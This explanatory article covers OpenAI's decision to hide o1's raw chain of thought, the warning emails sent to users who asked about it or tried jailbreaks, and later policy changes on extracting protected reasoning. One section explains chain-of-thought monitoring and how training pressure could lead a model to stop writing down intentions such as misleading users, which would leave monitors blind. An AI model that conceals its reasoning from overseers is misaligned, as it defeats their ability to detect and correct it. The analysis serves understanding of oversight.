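# OpenAI's warnings to users who probed o1's hidden reasoning

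## What o1 hid from its users, and the reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI released o1-preview, a large language model, on 12 September 2024, along with a smaller and cheaper version, o1-mini. They were the company's first reasoning models, which wrote out their working at length before answering a question. OpenAI hid this working from users. People using o1 in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, saw a short summary of it, and programmers who built o1 into their own software saw none of it. Some users who asked about the hidden working received emails from OpenAI warning them to stop, and Business Insider told its readers that asking risked a ban.

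OpenAI first released the models only to paying customers. OpenAI (2024) announced that subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Team plans could use them immediately, with a limit of 30 messages a week to o1-preview, which the company raised to 50 five days later. Developers could also use the models through the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and get text back, for a fee based on the amount of text. OpenAI limited API access to accounts in its fifth usage tier. The software developer Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that this tier required at least $1,000 in past spending.

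### Step-by-step working before o1

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it. So a model that writes down intermediate steps can use them when it writes the answer. These steps are usually called a chain of thought.

In a talk he gave with two colleagues, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 researcher Giambattista Parascandolo showed how this had worked in 2021 with GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked GPT-3 how many kilos of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 bags and then another 17, at 7 kilos a bag. It answered 46, which is the number of bags. When they told it to think about the problem first, without retraining it, it wrote that the first lot weighed 203 kilos and the second 119, and gave the correct total of 322. Willison traces the best-known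 wording of this trick, "think step by step", to a paper of May 2022.

GPT-3's reply included the 203 and the 119, so anyone who had asked for the steps could check them. In another of Parascandolo's examples, GPT-3 had to count the musical instruments among a clarinet, a piano and a dog. It wrote that a piano is not an instrument, and answered one. A reader could tell from the answer alone that something had gone wrong, but needed the steps to see where.

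But prompting produced short, unreliable chains, and good examples to learn from were scarce because, as Parascandolo put it, people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere. For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Parascandolo's colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said this led to longer chains, in which the model catches its own mistakes, drops an approach that isn't working and splits a hard problem into easier ones. When an audience member asked what "thinking" means in technical terms, El-Kishky said the model uses computation to try things out in its own text instead of replying right away.

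Users of o1 no longer had to ask for step-by-step reasoning. In late 2024, OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, advised against prompts such as "explain your reasoning", saying that the model reasons internally anyway and that such instructions sometimes make results worse. But the steps were also no longer part of the reply, and OpenAI did not show users the separate text that contained them.

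### Between the question and the answer

Suppose a user asked o1 how long a train was moving if it left at 9:40, arrived at 13:05 and stood still for 25 minutes on the way. The model would first generate its raw chain of thought, which is the text before any filtering or summarizing. There it might get the subtraction wrong, notice that the result is impossible, redo it as 3 hours 25 minutes, take off the stop and check the sum. Then, after a wait the user would notice, it would write the answer, three hours. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, described a pause of some seconds while the software worked out of sight, and according to the developer guide, hard problems could take several minutes.

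ChatGPT showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that a model generates this summary. Willison concluded from the published examples that a separate mechanism turned the steps into something easier to read. The summary was new text about the chain, and it could leave things out. In the train example, it might mention working out the journey time and subtracting the stop, but skip the false start. Thompson's *o1* (2024) quotes a developer Q&A in which OpenAI said of the summary that there was "no guarantee of faithfulness to the actual reasoning".

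In 2024, the API returned the answer and a count of the tokens the model had used to reach it, but no summary of the reasoning.

| For the train question | ChatGPT user | API developer | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought, with the false start | no | no | yes |
| Reasoning summary | yes | no | yes |
| Answer: three hours | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of hidden tokens (say, 320) | no | yes | yes |

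Developers paid for the hidden reasoning even though they could not see it. OpenAI bills these tokens, which its guide calls "reasoning tokens", at the output rate. The guide's sample bill has 400 input tokens and 600 output tokens, 500 of which are reasoning tokens. *o1 Preview*, the model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation, lists prices of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the question costs 0.6 cents, the visible answer 0.6 cents and the hidden reasoning 3 cents, or a little over 70 percent of the total.

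That is little for one question, but a chain could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The guide recommended setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which would cost $1.50 if the model used them all. It also warned that if the model reached its token limit while still reasoning, the developer would pay for the reasoning and receive no answer.

According to the guide, the API dropped o1's reasoning tokens from the conversation after each answer and carried only the questions and answers forward. A developer who asked in the next message how the model had arrived at "three hours" would therefore get a new explanation, written without access to the original reasoning.

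Developers noticed that they saw less of o1's reasoning than ChatGPT subscribers did. In *How to print o1 reasoning token*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them asked why the API could not print the reasoning if ChatGPT could show it. Another replied that ChatGPT did not show all of it either.

Outsiders had some idea of what the raw text looked like because OpenAI published a few examples that it had selected. The launch post shows o1-preview's chains of thought on several hard problems, one of which is to break a cipher. The model counts letters, tries and abandons anagrams and simple substitutions, and eventually finds that each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them in the alphabet. The decoded message says that there are three Rs in "strawberry". El-Kishky scrolled through this chain in the talk and compared it to how a person would approach the puzzle.

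### Why OpenAI withheld the raw text

OpenAI explains the decision in two paragraphs of the launch post, under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought". Most of the explanation is about keeping the option to monitor the chain. OpenAI also cites user experience and competitive advantage, and says it does not want to show "an unaligned chain of thought" directly to users.

OpenAI's post argued that the company could "read the mind" of the model through its chain of thought if the chain was legible and faithful, meaning that it reflected what actually produced the answer. The company could then monitor the chain for signs, for example, that the model was manipulating the user. For this to work, OpenAI wrote, it could not train the chain to comply with its policies or to please users.

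Suppose that during training OpenAI had penalized every chain of thought in which the model considered misleading someone. The model could raise its score either by no longer considering it or by no longer writing it down, and the text would look equally clean in both cases. A monitor reading that text later would have lost the evidence it was looking for.

OpenAI's reluctance to show users the text follows from this. The chain is worth monitoring because nobody has trained it to be polite, safe or accurate, but for the same reason it may contain material that OpenAI would never allow in an answer. The company made the same connection a year later for two models whose chains anyone can read. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI left their chains untrained for the sake of monitoring and considered them unfit to show users without filtering.

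*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that hiding the reasoning from users also removes any pressure to make it look good at the expense of being useful. If OpenAI had shown the raw text, users would have complained about it, and the company would have been constantly tempted to train the embarrassing parts away.

This case is coherent, but it depends heavily on the chain of thought being "faithful and legible". The post assumes both and presents no test of faithfulness. In September 2024, monitoring was also still a plan that OpenAI "may wish" to carry out, but by March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* listed chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers of defense.

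The safety section of the same post seems to conflict with the claim that the chain of thought was free of policy training. In it, OpenAI says it worked its rules for model behavior into the chain of thought, and credits this with making o1-preview safer. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to do what its developer trained it not to do), the share of safe responses rose from 71 percent for the earlier GPT-4o to 93 percent for o1-preview.

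OpenAI most likely taught the model the rules and how to reason about them, and did not penalize it for what it then wrote in its chain of thought. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024, is consistent with this. In its main example, the model decodes a disguised request, recognizes the trick, goes through the relevant policies and refuses. Still, when a model has been trained to go through policies, its chain of thought is not quite in "unaltered form", the launch post's phrase.

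Secondhand accounts of o1's training disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the model was rewarded only for the quality of its final answer. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a 2024 newsletter article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says it was also rewarded for desirable reasoning steps. If the newsletter is right, the monitoring argument is somewhat weaker, depending on which steps counted as desirable.

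The post doesn't elaborate on user experience. The concern may have been that few people want to scroll through thousands of words of abandoned attempts before reaching an answer. That would justify hiding the raw text behind a button, but it is a weak reason to refuse it to users who ask for it.

OpenAI also mentioned competitive advantage without explaining it. Willison took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and raw chains of thought are especially useful for it. The answer "three hours" teaches a second model the solution to one question about a train, but the full chain can teach it how to notice an impossible result and recover. Parascandolo had said that records of this kind of reasoning were very hard to find. OpenAI had spent heavily to produce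 them, and including them in replies would have made them available to competitors.

These reasons do not all justify the same amount of hiding. Concern about unfiltered text justifies a filter, such as ChatGPT's reasoning summary, but does not explain why developers, who were paying for the reasoning by the token, didn't get even the summary. Competition might explain it, since the API is the natural place to collect model output in bulk. Haste might also explain it, since the API version of o1 launched without streaming, system messages or the ability to call other software, and OpenAI described it as a beta. OpenAI later added summaries to the API but kept the raw tokens hidden, as the 2026 edition of its *Reasoning models* confirms.

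OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer. Willison objected. He wrote that interpretability and transparency were "everything" to him as a developer, and that running a complex prompt with key details of its evaluation hidden felt like a big step backwards. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter, more favorable to o1 overall, agreed that hiding the reasoning made the models less transparent than their predecessors and might make them less valuable for some uses.

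Neither the launch post nor the developer guide told users not to ask o1 about its reasoning. The closest statement was a tip in the guide, given as advice on getting better results, that prompting the model to "explain your reasoning" was unnecessary.

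## The warning emails of September 2024

The first warning seems to have gone out on Thursday 12 September, the day of the release. On Friday, Marco Figueroa posted on X that he had received an email from OpenAI "yesterday after all my jailbreaks". Figueroa manages bug bounty programs for generative AI at Mozilla, which pay people who report security flaws. Also on Friday, an X user called thebes reported getting "the scary letter" for any prompt that contained the words "reasoning trace", another name for a chain of thought. Other users also posted that they had received warnings.

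Over the following days, people compared their experiences in *New reasoning models*, the release thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Some had seen a message in ChatGPT saying their request might violate the usage policy and they should try a different prompt. Developers got a similar rejection from the API. One participant warned that OpenAI would block any attempt to uncover the actual reasoning and might then send an email threatening a ban.

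Benj Edwards reported on the emails in Ars Technica on Monday 16 September, and WIRED republished the article. Business Insider, Futurism, PC Gamer and 80 Level, a site for game developers, covered the story over the next two days. They relied on Edwards or WIRED and on the same few posts on X, so they added little independent reporting.

### What the email said

The email was a few sentences long. OpenAI first told the recipient that requests from their account, "flagged by our systems", had broken its policies against circumventing safeguards.

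OpenAI had described those systems a year and a half earlier in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It used human reviewers together with automated detectors, some based on machine learning and others on fixed rules. Users who repeatedly sent forbidden material could expect a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. The reviewers checked that the detectors were working and studied how people used the models. A user could therefore receive a warning without anyone having read the conversation, although someone might have. In PC Gamer's article *Please halt this activity*, a writer who had worked on training this kind of model reminded readers that many insiders can look through conversations when they have a reason to.

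The email did not mention chains of thought or identify the offending requests. It asked recipients to "halt this activity" and follow the terms of use and usage policies, but the only activity it described was circumventing safeguards. Figueroa knew what he had been doing, but someone who had typed a single question about how the model worked would have had to guess what prompted the warning.

OpenAI then warned that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". Lodhi explained in *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* that this was OpenAI's internal name for o1. Taken literally, the warning meant that a subscriber who carried on could lose o1 but keep ChatGPT with its older models.

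Most of the coverage described this as a ban. Landymore's Futurism article, *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, used the word in its title, which refers to o1 by its code name, and quoted the narrower threat just below. Figueroa also wrote of being on "the get banned list". The word was accurate in the sense that users could be banned from o1, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that they were about to lose their whole accounts.

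OpenAI later documented a similar procedure for a newer model. *Safety checks* says that if an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, and if such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access to GPT-5. So OpenAI may well have meant the September wording literally. But it did not promise to limit the penalty to loss of access to a model, and its current help page, *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, tells users that violations after a warning may lead to permanent deactivation of the account.

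The email ended by telling recipients how to appeal if they thought OpenAI had made a mistake. On the forum, users directed each other to the support chat on OpenAI's help site. One user wrote to the chat and reported a day later that the "false flag" seemed to be gone.

### What people had typed

Some recipients said they were warned for using a particular phrase, others for asking the model about its reasoning, and others for trying to jailbreak it.

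The phrase that users linked to the warnings was usually "reasoning trace". Thebes wrote that the email came whenever the words appeared, which suggests more than one attempt, but did not say how many. Lodhi reports that two other people confirmed it, Lukas Bogacz and Riley Goodside. Goodside was a prompt engineer at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. A fourth user, Dyusha Gritsevskiy, attributed an email to the words "internal reasoning".

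Edwards cited Goodside's confirmation in support of thebes's account of a warning email, but according to *Please halt this activity*, the warning Goodside posted had appeared inside the chat. It followed an instruction to the model *not* to say anything about its reasoning trace. Business Insider described the same screenshot and identified the model as o1-mini. The screenshot shows that ChatGPT objected to a prompt containing the phrase "reasoning trace", but not that the phrase produced an email.

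Complaints on the developer forum were mostly about rejected questions. One participant wrote that OpenAI had banned asking o1 how it thinks or reasons, and that the API rejected direct questions of this kind "over and over in any variation".

Another participant in *New reasoning models* came close to running a controlled test. The prompt asked the model to host and play Wumpus World, a textbook exercise in which a player explores a cave while avoiding pits and a monster, and it ended with the sentence "Show your thought process before choosing a move." ChatGPT's 4o mini model accepted the prompt, but o1-preview rejected it until the participant removed the last sentence. Each version was tried only once, but this is better evidence than most of what appeared on X because the two versions differed by a single sentence.

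Figueroa's case is different because he had deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. He described this as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and protested, "OpenAI, we are researching for good!" He did not say in his post that the jailbreaks were aimed at the hidden reasoning. OpenAI might have sent the same email if he had been trying to get forbidden instructions out of an older model. His account is good evidence that OpenAI sent the emails, and sent them quickly, but it provides little evidence of whether asking o1 about its reasoning was enough to receive one.

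| Who | What they reported typing | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| thebes | any prompt with "reasoning trace" | email |
| Lukas Bogacz | "reasoning trace" | a flag on the account |
| Riley Goodside | an instruction not to discuss the "reasoning trace" | warning in the chat |
| Dyusha Gritsevskiy | "internal reasoning" | email |
| Forum user, ChatGPT | "Show your thought process before choosing a move" | rejection in the chat |
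| Forum user, API | questions about how o1 reasoned | repeated errors |
| Marco Figueroa | a series of jailbreaks | email |

The right-hand column matters because much of the coverage treated a rejected prompt and a warning email as the same event. A rejection meant the user didn't get an answer to that prompt, whereas the email put their access to the model at risk. Some rejections may have counted towards an email, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how many triggered one.

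### What kind of filter would do this

If OpenAI was matching phrases, the filter could have been a simple blocklist. A blocklist takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. It would flag thebes and Goodside, but also a student who asked o1 to define "reasoning trace" for an essay. *Our commitment to community safety*, a 2026 OpenAI post mainly about violence and threats, includes blocklists among the company's detection tools.

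*Please halt this activity* took Goodside's screenshot as "pretty concrete evidence" that certain phrases were off limits regardless of context. That may be right, but a filter that tries to judge meaning could have made the same mistake. A classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) can be good at recognizing what a prompt is about and bad at noticing the word "not". The Wumpus World prompt is also hard to explain with a short list of banned phrases, since it doesn't contain "reasoning trace" or even "reasoning". Either the list was longer than people on X thought, or the filter was judging meaning.

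A filter that flagged questions about the model's reasoning would explain both the forum reports and the Wumpus World result. Whether it was raising false alarms depends on what OpenAI wanted to stop. If OpenAI wanted to stop users from asking about the reasoning at all, the filter worked as intended, but the email described the offense badly, since asking a question is not much like circumventing a safeguard. If OpenAI only wanted to stop people from extracting the raw chain of thought, then nearly every warning sent to someone for writing "show your thought process", a habit from earlier models, was a false alarm.

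The email at least fits the conduct when users attempt jailbreaks. Figueroa objected that he meant well, not that the system had misread his prompts, and a filter can't determine intent from the text.

These possibilities can coexist. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers working together, and a jailbreak might trigger either.

Even a fairly accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms if real attempts were rare. Suppose users sent o1 a million prompts a day and 100 of them were attempts to extract its hidden reasoning. If a filter caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other prompts, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong.

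OpenAI could send fewer mistaken warnings by emailing only people with several flags, and the 2023 report says that OpenAI acted against users who broke the rules repeatedly. This works well if the errors are independent of each other. At one error per thousand prompts, a subscriber who sent 30 messages in a week would have about four chances in a million of collecting three false flags. But one person's prompts tend to be similar, so the same error can recur. Someone who ended every prompt with "explain your reasoning" could collect three flags in an afternoon and be classed as a repeat offender.

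Forum users had other theories. One suggested that o1 might be checking prompts against policies it had learned and rejecting some of them. The same user reported that the API could spend a minute on a request and then return only an error, which suggests that at least some of the checking happened after the model had started working. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI charged for those requests. If a filter was also checking what the model wrote, users could receive warnings for text they had neither written nor seen. The person who tried the Wumpus World prompt guessed that o1's own thought process had produced the forbidden material.

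That would help explain some odd cases in the same thread. One user was building a browser game in which animals hunt each other, and received a policy message after working on it with the model for some time without problems. Another was asking about music theory and had just pasted in a large piece of C++ code. The person who replied to the first user said that the moderation settings on o1 were "a little sensitive" and that someone would look at them, and guessed that a violence detector had reacted to the hunting. The reply was not presented as an official statement. Some of these flags may have had nothing to do with protecting the chain of thought.

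### How much the posts can prove

OpenAI published no figure for how many people received the email, and the press named only a handful. There is little doubt that ChatGPT users received such emails, since several independently posted the same wording. The causes are much less certain. Most recipients inferred the cause from their recent prompts, and the email gave them nothing to check it against. A screenshot of one prompt also leaves out earlier ones, which could matter if OpenAI counted violations over time.

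The people who posted were not a representative sample either. Many were on X because they liked testing the limits of new models. People also complain when a filter blocks something harmless, but not when it lets something through. A participant in *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a later forum thread about rejected prompts, made this point, guessing that 99 percent of reports to OpenAI would be about wrongly blocked prompts however good the filter was. One would expect many false-alarm stories from a bad filter, but also from a decent one with millions of users.

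The coverage includes no statement from OpenAI about the emails. For the company's side, Lodhi and *Please halt this activity* quoted the reasons OpenAI gave in its launch post for hiding the reasoning. OpenAI published that post before anyone received a warning.

There is also no documented case from September of OpenAI carrying out the threat. None of the people named in the press said they had lost access to o1. The closest case is the user with the hunting game, who reported being "banned" for a week. But OpenAI was still limiting messages by the week, and others in the thread were locked out for days just because they had reached the limit. The user had been generating thousands of lines of code and also suspected the limit. Later the user reported that OpenAI's staff had apparently reviewed the conversation and lifted the ban. That could be true, but OpenAI also raised the o1-preview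 limit that week, which might have restored the user's access.

Clearer reports of lost access came around December from developers using the API. In the forum thread *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, one developer reported getting that error from o1-mini for every prompt, while GPT-4o worked normally. The developer kept retrying, and OpenAI then disabled the account's API service and sent an email saying that someone in the organization was using the API "in ways that violate our policies". Another participant, a customer since GPT-3, had lost an account shortly after starting to use the o1 models and took weeks to get it back.

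By this time OpenAI's error message included a hint about the cause, a link to the developer guide's prompting advice, which had a tip about "explain your reasoning". But the developer with the disabled account said the rejected prompt came from that guide. The prompt asked for a small Python program and told the model to supply its reasoning only at the beginning and end. Another participant blamed the words "supply your reasoning" and said the phrase might as well be banned. That participant then ran the original prompt on o1-mini in ChatGPT and got a normal answer.

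Other reports are hard to explain by a filter that judged only the text. One person got the error after typing "hi". The developer who had lost API access registered a new account, and o1-mini worked there. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a user's prompt of about 400 lines of code failed, and the user usually still got the error after cutting it to two lines. These errors seem more likely to have come from a flag on the account, or a bug, than from the content of the prompt.

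One developer in *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy* ran rejected prompts through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content such as threats and hate speech, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it uses an internal version of this tool on ChatGPT. That version may be stricter, but the result still suggests that o1 had an additional check of its own and that developers could not test a prompt against it in advance.

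Software between the user and the model made the cause of a warning harder to find. In *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, a developer using a coding assistant called Roo Cline asked o1 to add a way for users to edit and delete conversations in a chat program, and got the warning. Assistants of this kind usually add long instructions to each request, so the developer may not have written the words that triggered it. A participant in the December thread asked whether one malicious customer could get a company's whole developer account suspended by typing the wrong thing into its app. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread.

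## The rule behind the warnings, 2024 to 2026

In its September 2024 emails, OpenAI accused recipients of breaking its policies against circumventing safeguards. The wording matches a rule in its usage policies, which list forbidden uses and apply alongside its contracts. OpenAI had last revised these policies on 10 January 2024, eight months before it released o1, and they did not mention a model's reasoning. Asking about o1's reasoning could break the rule only if OpenAI counted hiding the reasoning as a safeguard.

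### "Respect our safeguards"

Most of OpenAI's January 2024 rules for all users were about harm, such as developing weapons or using the model's output to defraud or harass people. The fourth rule, "Respect our safeguards", read "don't circumvent safeguards or safety mitigations in our services", according to WiredWhite, a website that reproduced the list. OpenAI made exceptions for people it supported, such as the outside experts in its Red Teaming Network, and for research that followed its Sharing & Publication Policy.

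The rule did not define "safeguard." OpenAI could argue that hiding the raw chain of thought was one, because the summary in ChatGPT worked as a filter and anyone who got around the summary bypassed it.

OpenAI hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage, and most readers would not expect "safeguards", in a list about harming people, to include a measure that keeps rivals from copying a product. Seeing o1 make and correct a subtraction error does not harm a user. OpenAI could reply that the rule covered "safeguards" as well as "safety mitigations", so "safeguards" must include something more than safety. That reading is possible, but few users would have arrived at it on their own. OpenAI's current help page about account warnings gives as typical reasons getting around "built-in safety filters or content restrictions" and exploiting weaknesses to generate forbidden content, and does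 not mention reasoning.

This uncertainty matters less in Marco Figueroa's case. He received his email after a series of jailbreaks, which the rule covers whether or not the hidden reasoning was a safeguard.

Figueroa might have had a better argument under the research exception. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* lists research questions, including how its models work "mechanistically", whether outsiders can predict surprising behavior, and what kinds of red teaming could help uncover misuse. Someone checking whether o1's summaries matched its reasoning could fairly claim to be working on these questions. OpenAI could answer that listing a topic does not approve every method of studying it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had criticized this kind of gap six months earlier, finding that developers did not clearly state when their usage policies allowed red teaming.

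### What the contracts added

The usage policies applied to everyone, but users had different contracts depending on how they accessed o1. Individual subscribers to ChatGPT Plus came under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), effective 31 January. Developers using the API and subscribers to the Team plan came under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). Neither contract had a clause about reasoning, but the business terms had two closely related clauses.

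Clause 2(d) forbade customers to reverse engineer the service, "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks", or otherwise try to discover its source code or "underlying components". In a model extraction attack, someone queries a model many times and uses the replies to work out its parameters or build a copy that behaves like it. One chain of thought is not enough to copy o1, but fifty thousand would help someone train an imitation, and OpenAI could then argue fairly strongly that the clause applied.

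It is harder to say whether a chain of thought is an underlying component. The other items in the clause (source code, algorithms, systems) are parts of the technology, while a chain of thought is new text that the model generates for each question.

Clause 2(f) was shorter and broader. It barred customers from using "any method to extract data from the Services" except as the API permitted. A raw chain of thought is data, and OpenAI had designed the API not to return it. But a developer who asks for the reasoning in a prompt is using the API in the ordinary way. If o1 repeated part of its chain of thought in an answer, the developer could argue that the API had permitted the extraction.

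Paying for the hidden reasoning tokens did not give developers a right to see them. OpenAI's business terms gave customers ownership of their output but defined output as what customers *receive*, and they did not receive those tokens.

OpenAI could suspend a customer entirely, not just cut off access to one model, for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, although it promised reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to resolve the problem first. A customer who broke clause 2 also lost the usual protection against claims for indirect damages, such as lost profits. A cap of one year's fees still applied to most claims, unless the customer had acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct.

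These terms allowed the outcome feared in the December 2024 forum thread, that a company could lose its developer account because of one malicious customer. OpenAI held developers responsible for what people did through their applications, and it reserved the right to suspend either the person or the developer.

The consumer terms were closer to the language of the emails. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users may not reverse engineer the models, extract data automatically, or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". This list has changed little since the 2024 terms. OpenAI also requires users to follow its other rules, which the edition of 11 December 2024 described as the usage policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available" (OpenAI, 2024).

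### How OpenAI rewrote the rule

OpenAI next revised the usage policies on 29 January 2025. According to its changelog, the aim was to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", which suggests that the rule on safeguards did not change.

In May 2025, OpenAI added a ban on bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" to its contract for developers and businesses, the new Services Agreement. The 2023 business terms had no such clause, though the restrictions on reverse engineering and extracting data carried over from them. OpenAI no longer had to rely on its usage policies to accuse an API customer of circumventing a safeguard, because the contract itself now prohibited it.

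OpenAI had posted the next version of its usage policies by 3 October 2025, and it took effect on 29 October. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shortens the old rule to "circumventing our safeguards", one entry in a long list of forbidden uses, and omits the earlier exceptions for supported testers and for research.

The entry above it is "unsolicited safety testing". This one does seem to be new, since neither the 2024 rule on safeguards nor the January 2025 changelog contains anything like it. OpenAI does not explain the phrase. Taken literally, it covers a graduate student who measures how often ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests, because OpenAI did not ask for the measurement. OpenAI more likely meant tests of its own models than the use of ChatGPT to probe somebody else's systems, because the next entry is about OpenAI's own safeguards. The second reading is still possible, since the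 list is about what people may not use the services *for*.

If so, the rule became much stricter for researchers. Under the January 2024 rule, someone who followed the publication policy could claim an exception without asking OpenAI. From October 2025, they needed OpenAI to request the testing or at least agree to it.

OpenAI first mentioned reasoning in the version of its *Usage policies* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 and effective 20 November. A new section on training and developing models forbids attempts "to extract protected reasoning" by gaining access without authorization, reverse engineering, or getting around safeguards. The section does not define protected reasoning, but the term presumably means the raw chains of thought that OpenAI withholds.

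Most of the section is about competitors. OpenAI explains that training a model on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards that go with them. It forbids people to use those outputs to prepare training data, grade answers or select examples for a rival model, even if they do not train that model themselves. The sentence about protected reasoning has no condition about why someone wants it, though a security researcher who is not working on a rival model could argue that the section as a whole is not meant for them.

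OpenAI permits research, evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries", so researchers who extract protected reasoning by one of the three means break the rule even if their purpose is good. The policy also still bans circumventing safeguards and unsolicited safety testing. A company can therefore benchmark a model's accuracy without much worry, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model misrepresents its own reasoning has to guess whether OpenAI will call that evaluation or safety testing.

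OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says that the company "clarified" its existing restrictions on training other models, and does not mention reasoning. That description is partly accurate, because OpenAI already banned reverse engineering and circumventing safeguards, which ruled out most serious attempts at extraction. But OpenAI had not previously stated in its policies that users must not extract a model's reasoning.

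OpenAI gave exactly 30 days' notice of the update, the minimum its Services Agreement requires for updates that materially affect customers' rights or obligations. This is weak evidence that OpenAI saw the reasoning clause as a real change, because it may have given the notice for other parts of the update, such as the approval requirements for national security work.

The new clause may not yet apply to some large customers. Under the May 2025 agreement, a policy update does not apply to an order form signed before OpenAI gave notice of it, unless the update relates to a service or feature launched later. A company that signed in June 2026 could therefore remain under the older policies for the models it was already using. This would make little practical difference, because the company would still have agreed not to reverse engineer the service or bypass its protections.

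OpenAI did not add a reasoning clause to its *Service terms* (2026) when it updated them a week before the new policies took effect. The terms do require customers to use the API in accordance with its documentation, which has long included the tip about "explain your reasoning". OpenAI could in theory treat a developer who ignores the tip as in breach, but that would be a strained reading of the terms, since the tip was advice about getting better answers.

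### Three requests under the old and new rules

Suppose three people want to know how o1 worked out that the train was moving for three hours. One asks how it reached the answer. Another, a researcher, asks it to repeat its hidden reasoning word for word. The third, a red-teamer, uses a jailbreak to get the same text.

| Request | Policies of January 2024 | Policies of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
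| An explanation of the answer | no rule against it | no rule against it |
| The reasoning word for word | unclear, with a possible research exception | unclear, with no research exception |
| The reasoning, by jailbreak | forbidden unless an exception applied | forbidden without OpenAI's approval |

Asking the model for an explanation does not circumvent anything, because it is an ordinary question and OpenAI's filters can still act on the reply. The 2026 wording makes this clearer, since a question is not unauthorized access or reverse engineering either. If OpenAI sent warnings for such questions alone, as some users believed, it went further than its written rules. OpenAI can still refuse service to someone who has not broken a specific rule. In the 2025 and 2026 policies, it reserves the right to withhold access "where we reasonably believe it necessary to protect our service" or other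 people.

The researcher's request is the hard case. It asks for the text that OpenAI decided to hide, but it uses no trick, and the model can decline. Whether it was circumvention in 2024 depends on what one thinks the safeguard was. A polite request leaves the model's training to keep the chain private intact, but it could count as an attempt to defeat the safeguard if that was OpenAI's decision that users should not see the text. An API customer also had to consider clause 2(f), which included the words "any method". The researcher could have invoked the research exception, though OpenAI would have decided whether it applied.

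By November 2026, the researcher knows that OpenAI objects to the goal, but a plain request is most naturally read as falling outside all three banned means. Still, the ban covers attempts, so the model's refusal would not help the researcher. Someone who used a script to send ChatGPT the request five hundred times would also fall under the consumer terms' ban on automated extraction. If the project was about safety, OpenAI could call it unsolicited testing without showing that anyone circumvented anything.

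The jailbreak is a much clearer case. In 2024 the red-teamer needed one of the exceptions. Figueroa was in effect appealing to the research exception when he protested that he was "researching for good", but good intentions were not enough, because the research also had to follow OpenAI's publication policy. By November 2026 the red-teamer breaks the rules on protected reasoning and circumventing safeguards, and probably the one on unsolicited safety testing, with no general research exception to rely on.

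The consumer terms also let OpenAI decide when to enforce these rules. It may suspend an account if it "determines" that the user broke them. Failing to enforce a rule does not waive its right to do so later, so a user who had asked for hidden reasoning for months without trouble could not rely on that history.

### Appeals and approved exceptions

OpenAI calls a warning "a notice, not an immediate suspension", and lets people appeal it. According to its help page, they can use the link in the warning email, or a web form if they cannot open the email. They must give their user and organization numbers and can add context about how they use the service. People whose accounts OpenAI has suspended can appeal through its support team. OpenAI promises in its usage policies to "work to make things right" when it has made a mistake.

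OpenAI promises to answer appeals as promptly as possible but does not commit to a deadline. It also does not promise to identify the prompt behind the warning. This is a serious gap for someone who believes a filter misread a harmless question, because they have to guess which prompt to explain in the appeal. Business customers face a similar problem under the 2025 agreement. OpenAI agrees to help restore their access after it verifies that they have resolved the cause of the suspension, but they will find it difficult to do so if they don't know the cause.

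If an appeal fails, both kinds of contract require arbitration for most disputes that aren't settled informally within 60 days. Users can also take individual claims to small claims court. For consumers, OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what they paid for the service in the previous year. Few people would therefore find it worth pursuing a claim over a lost ChatGPT subscription.

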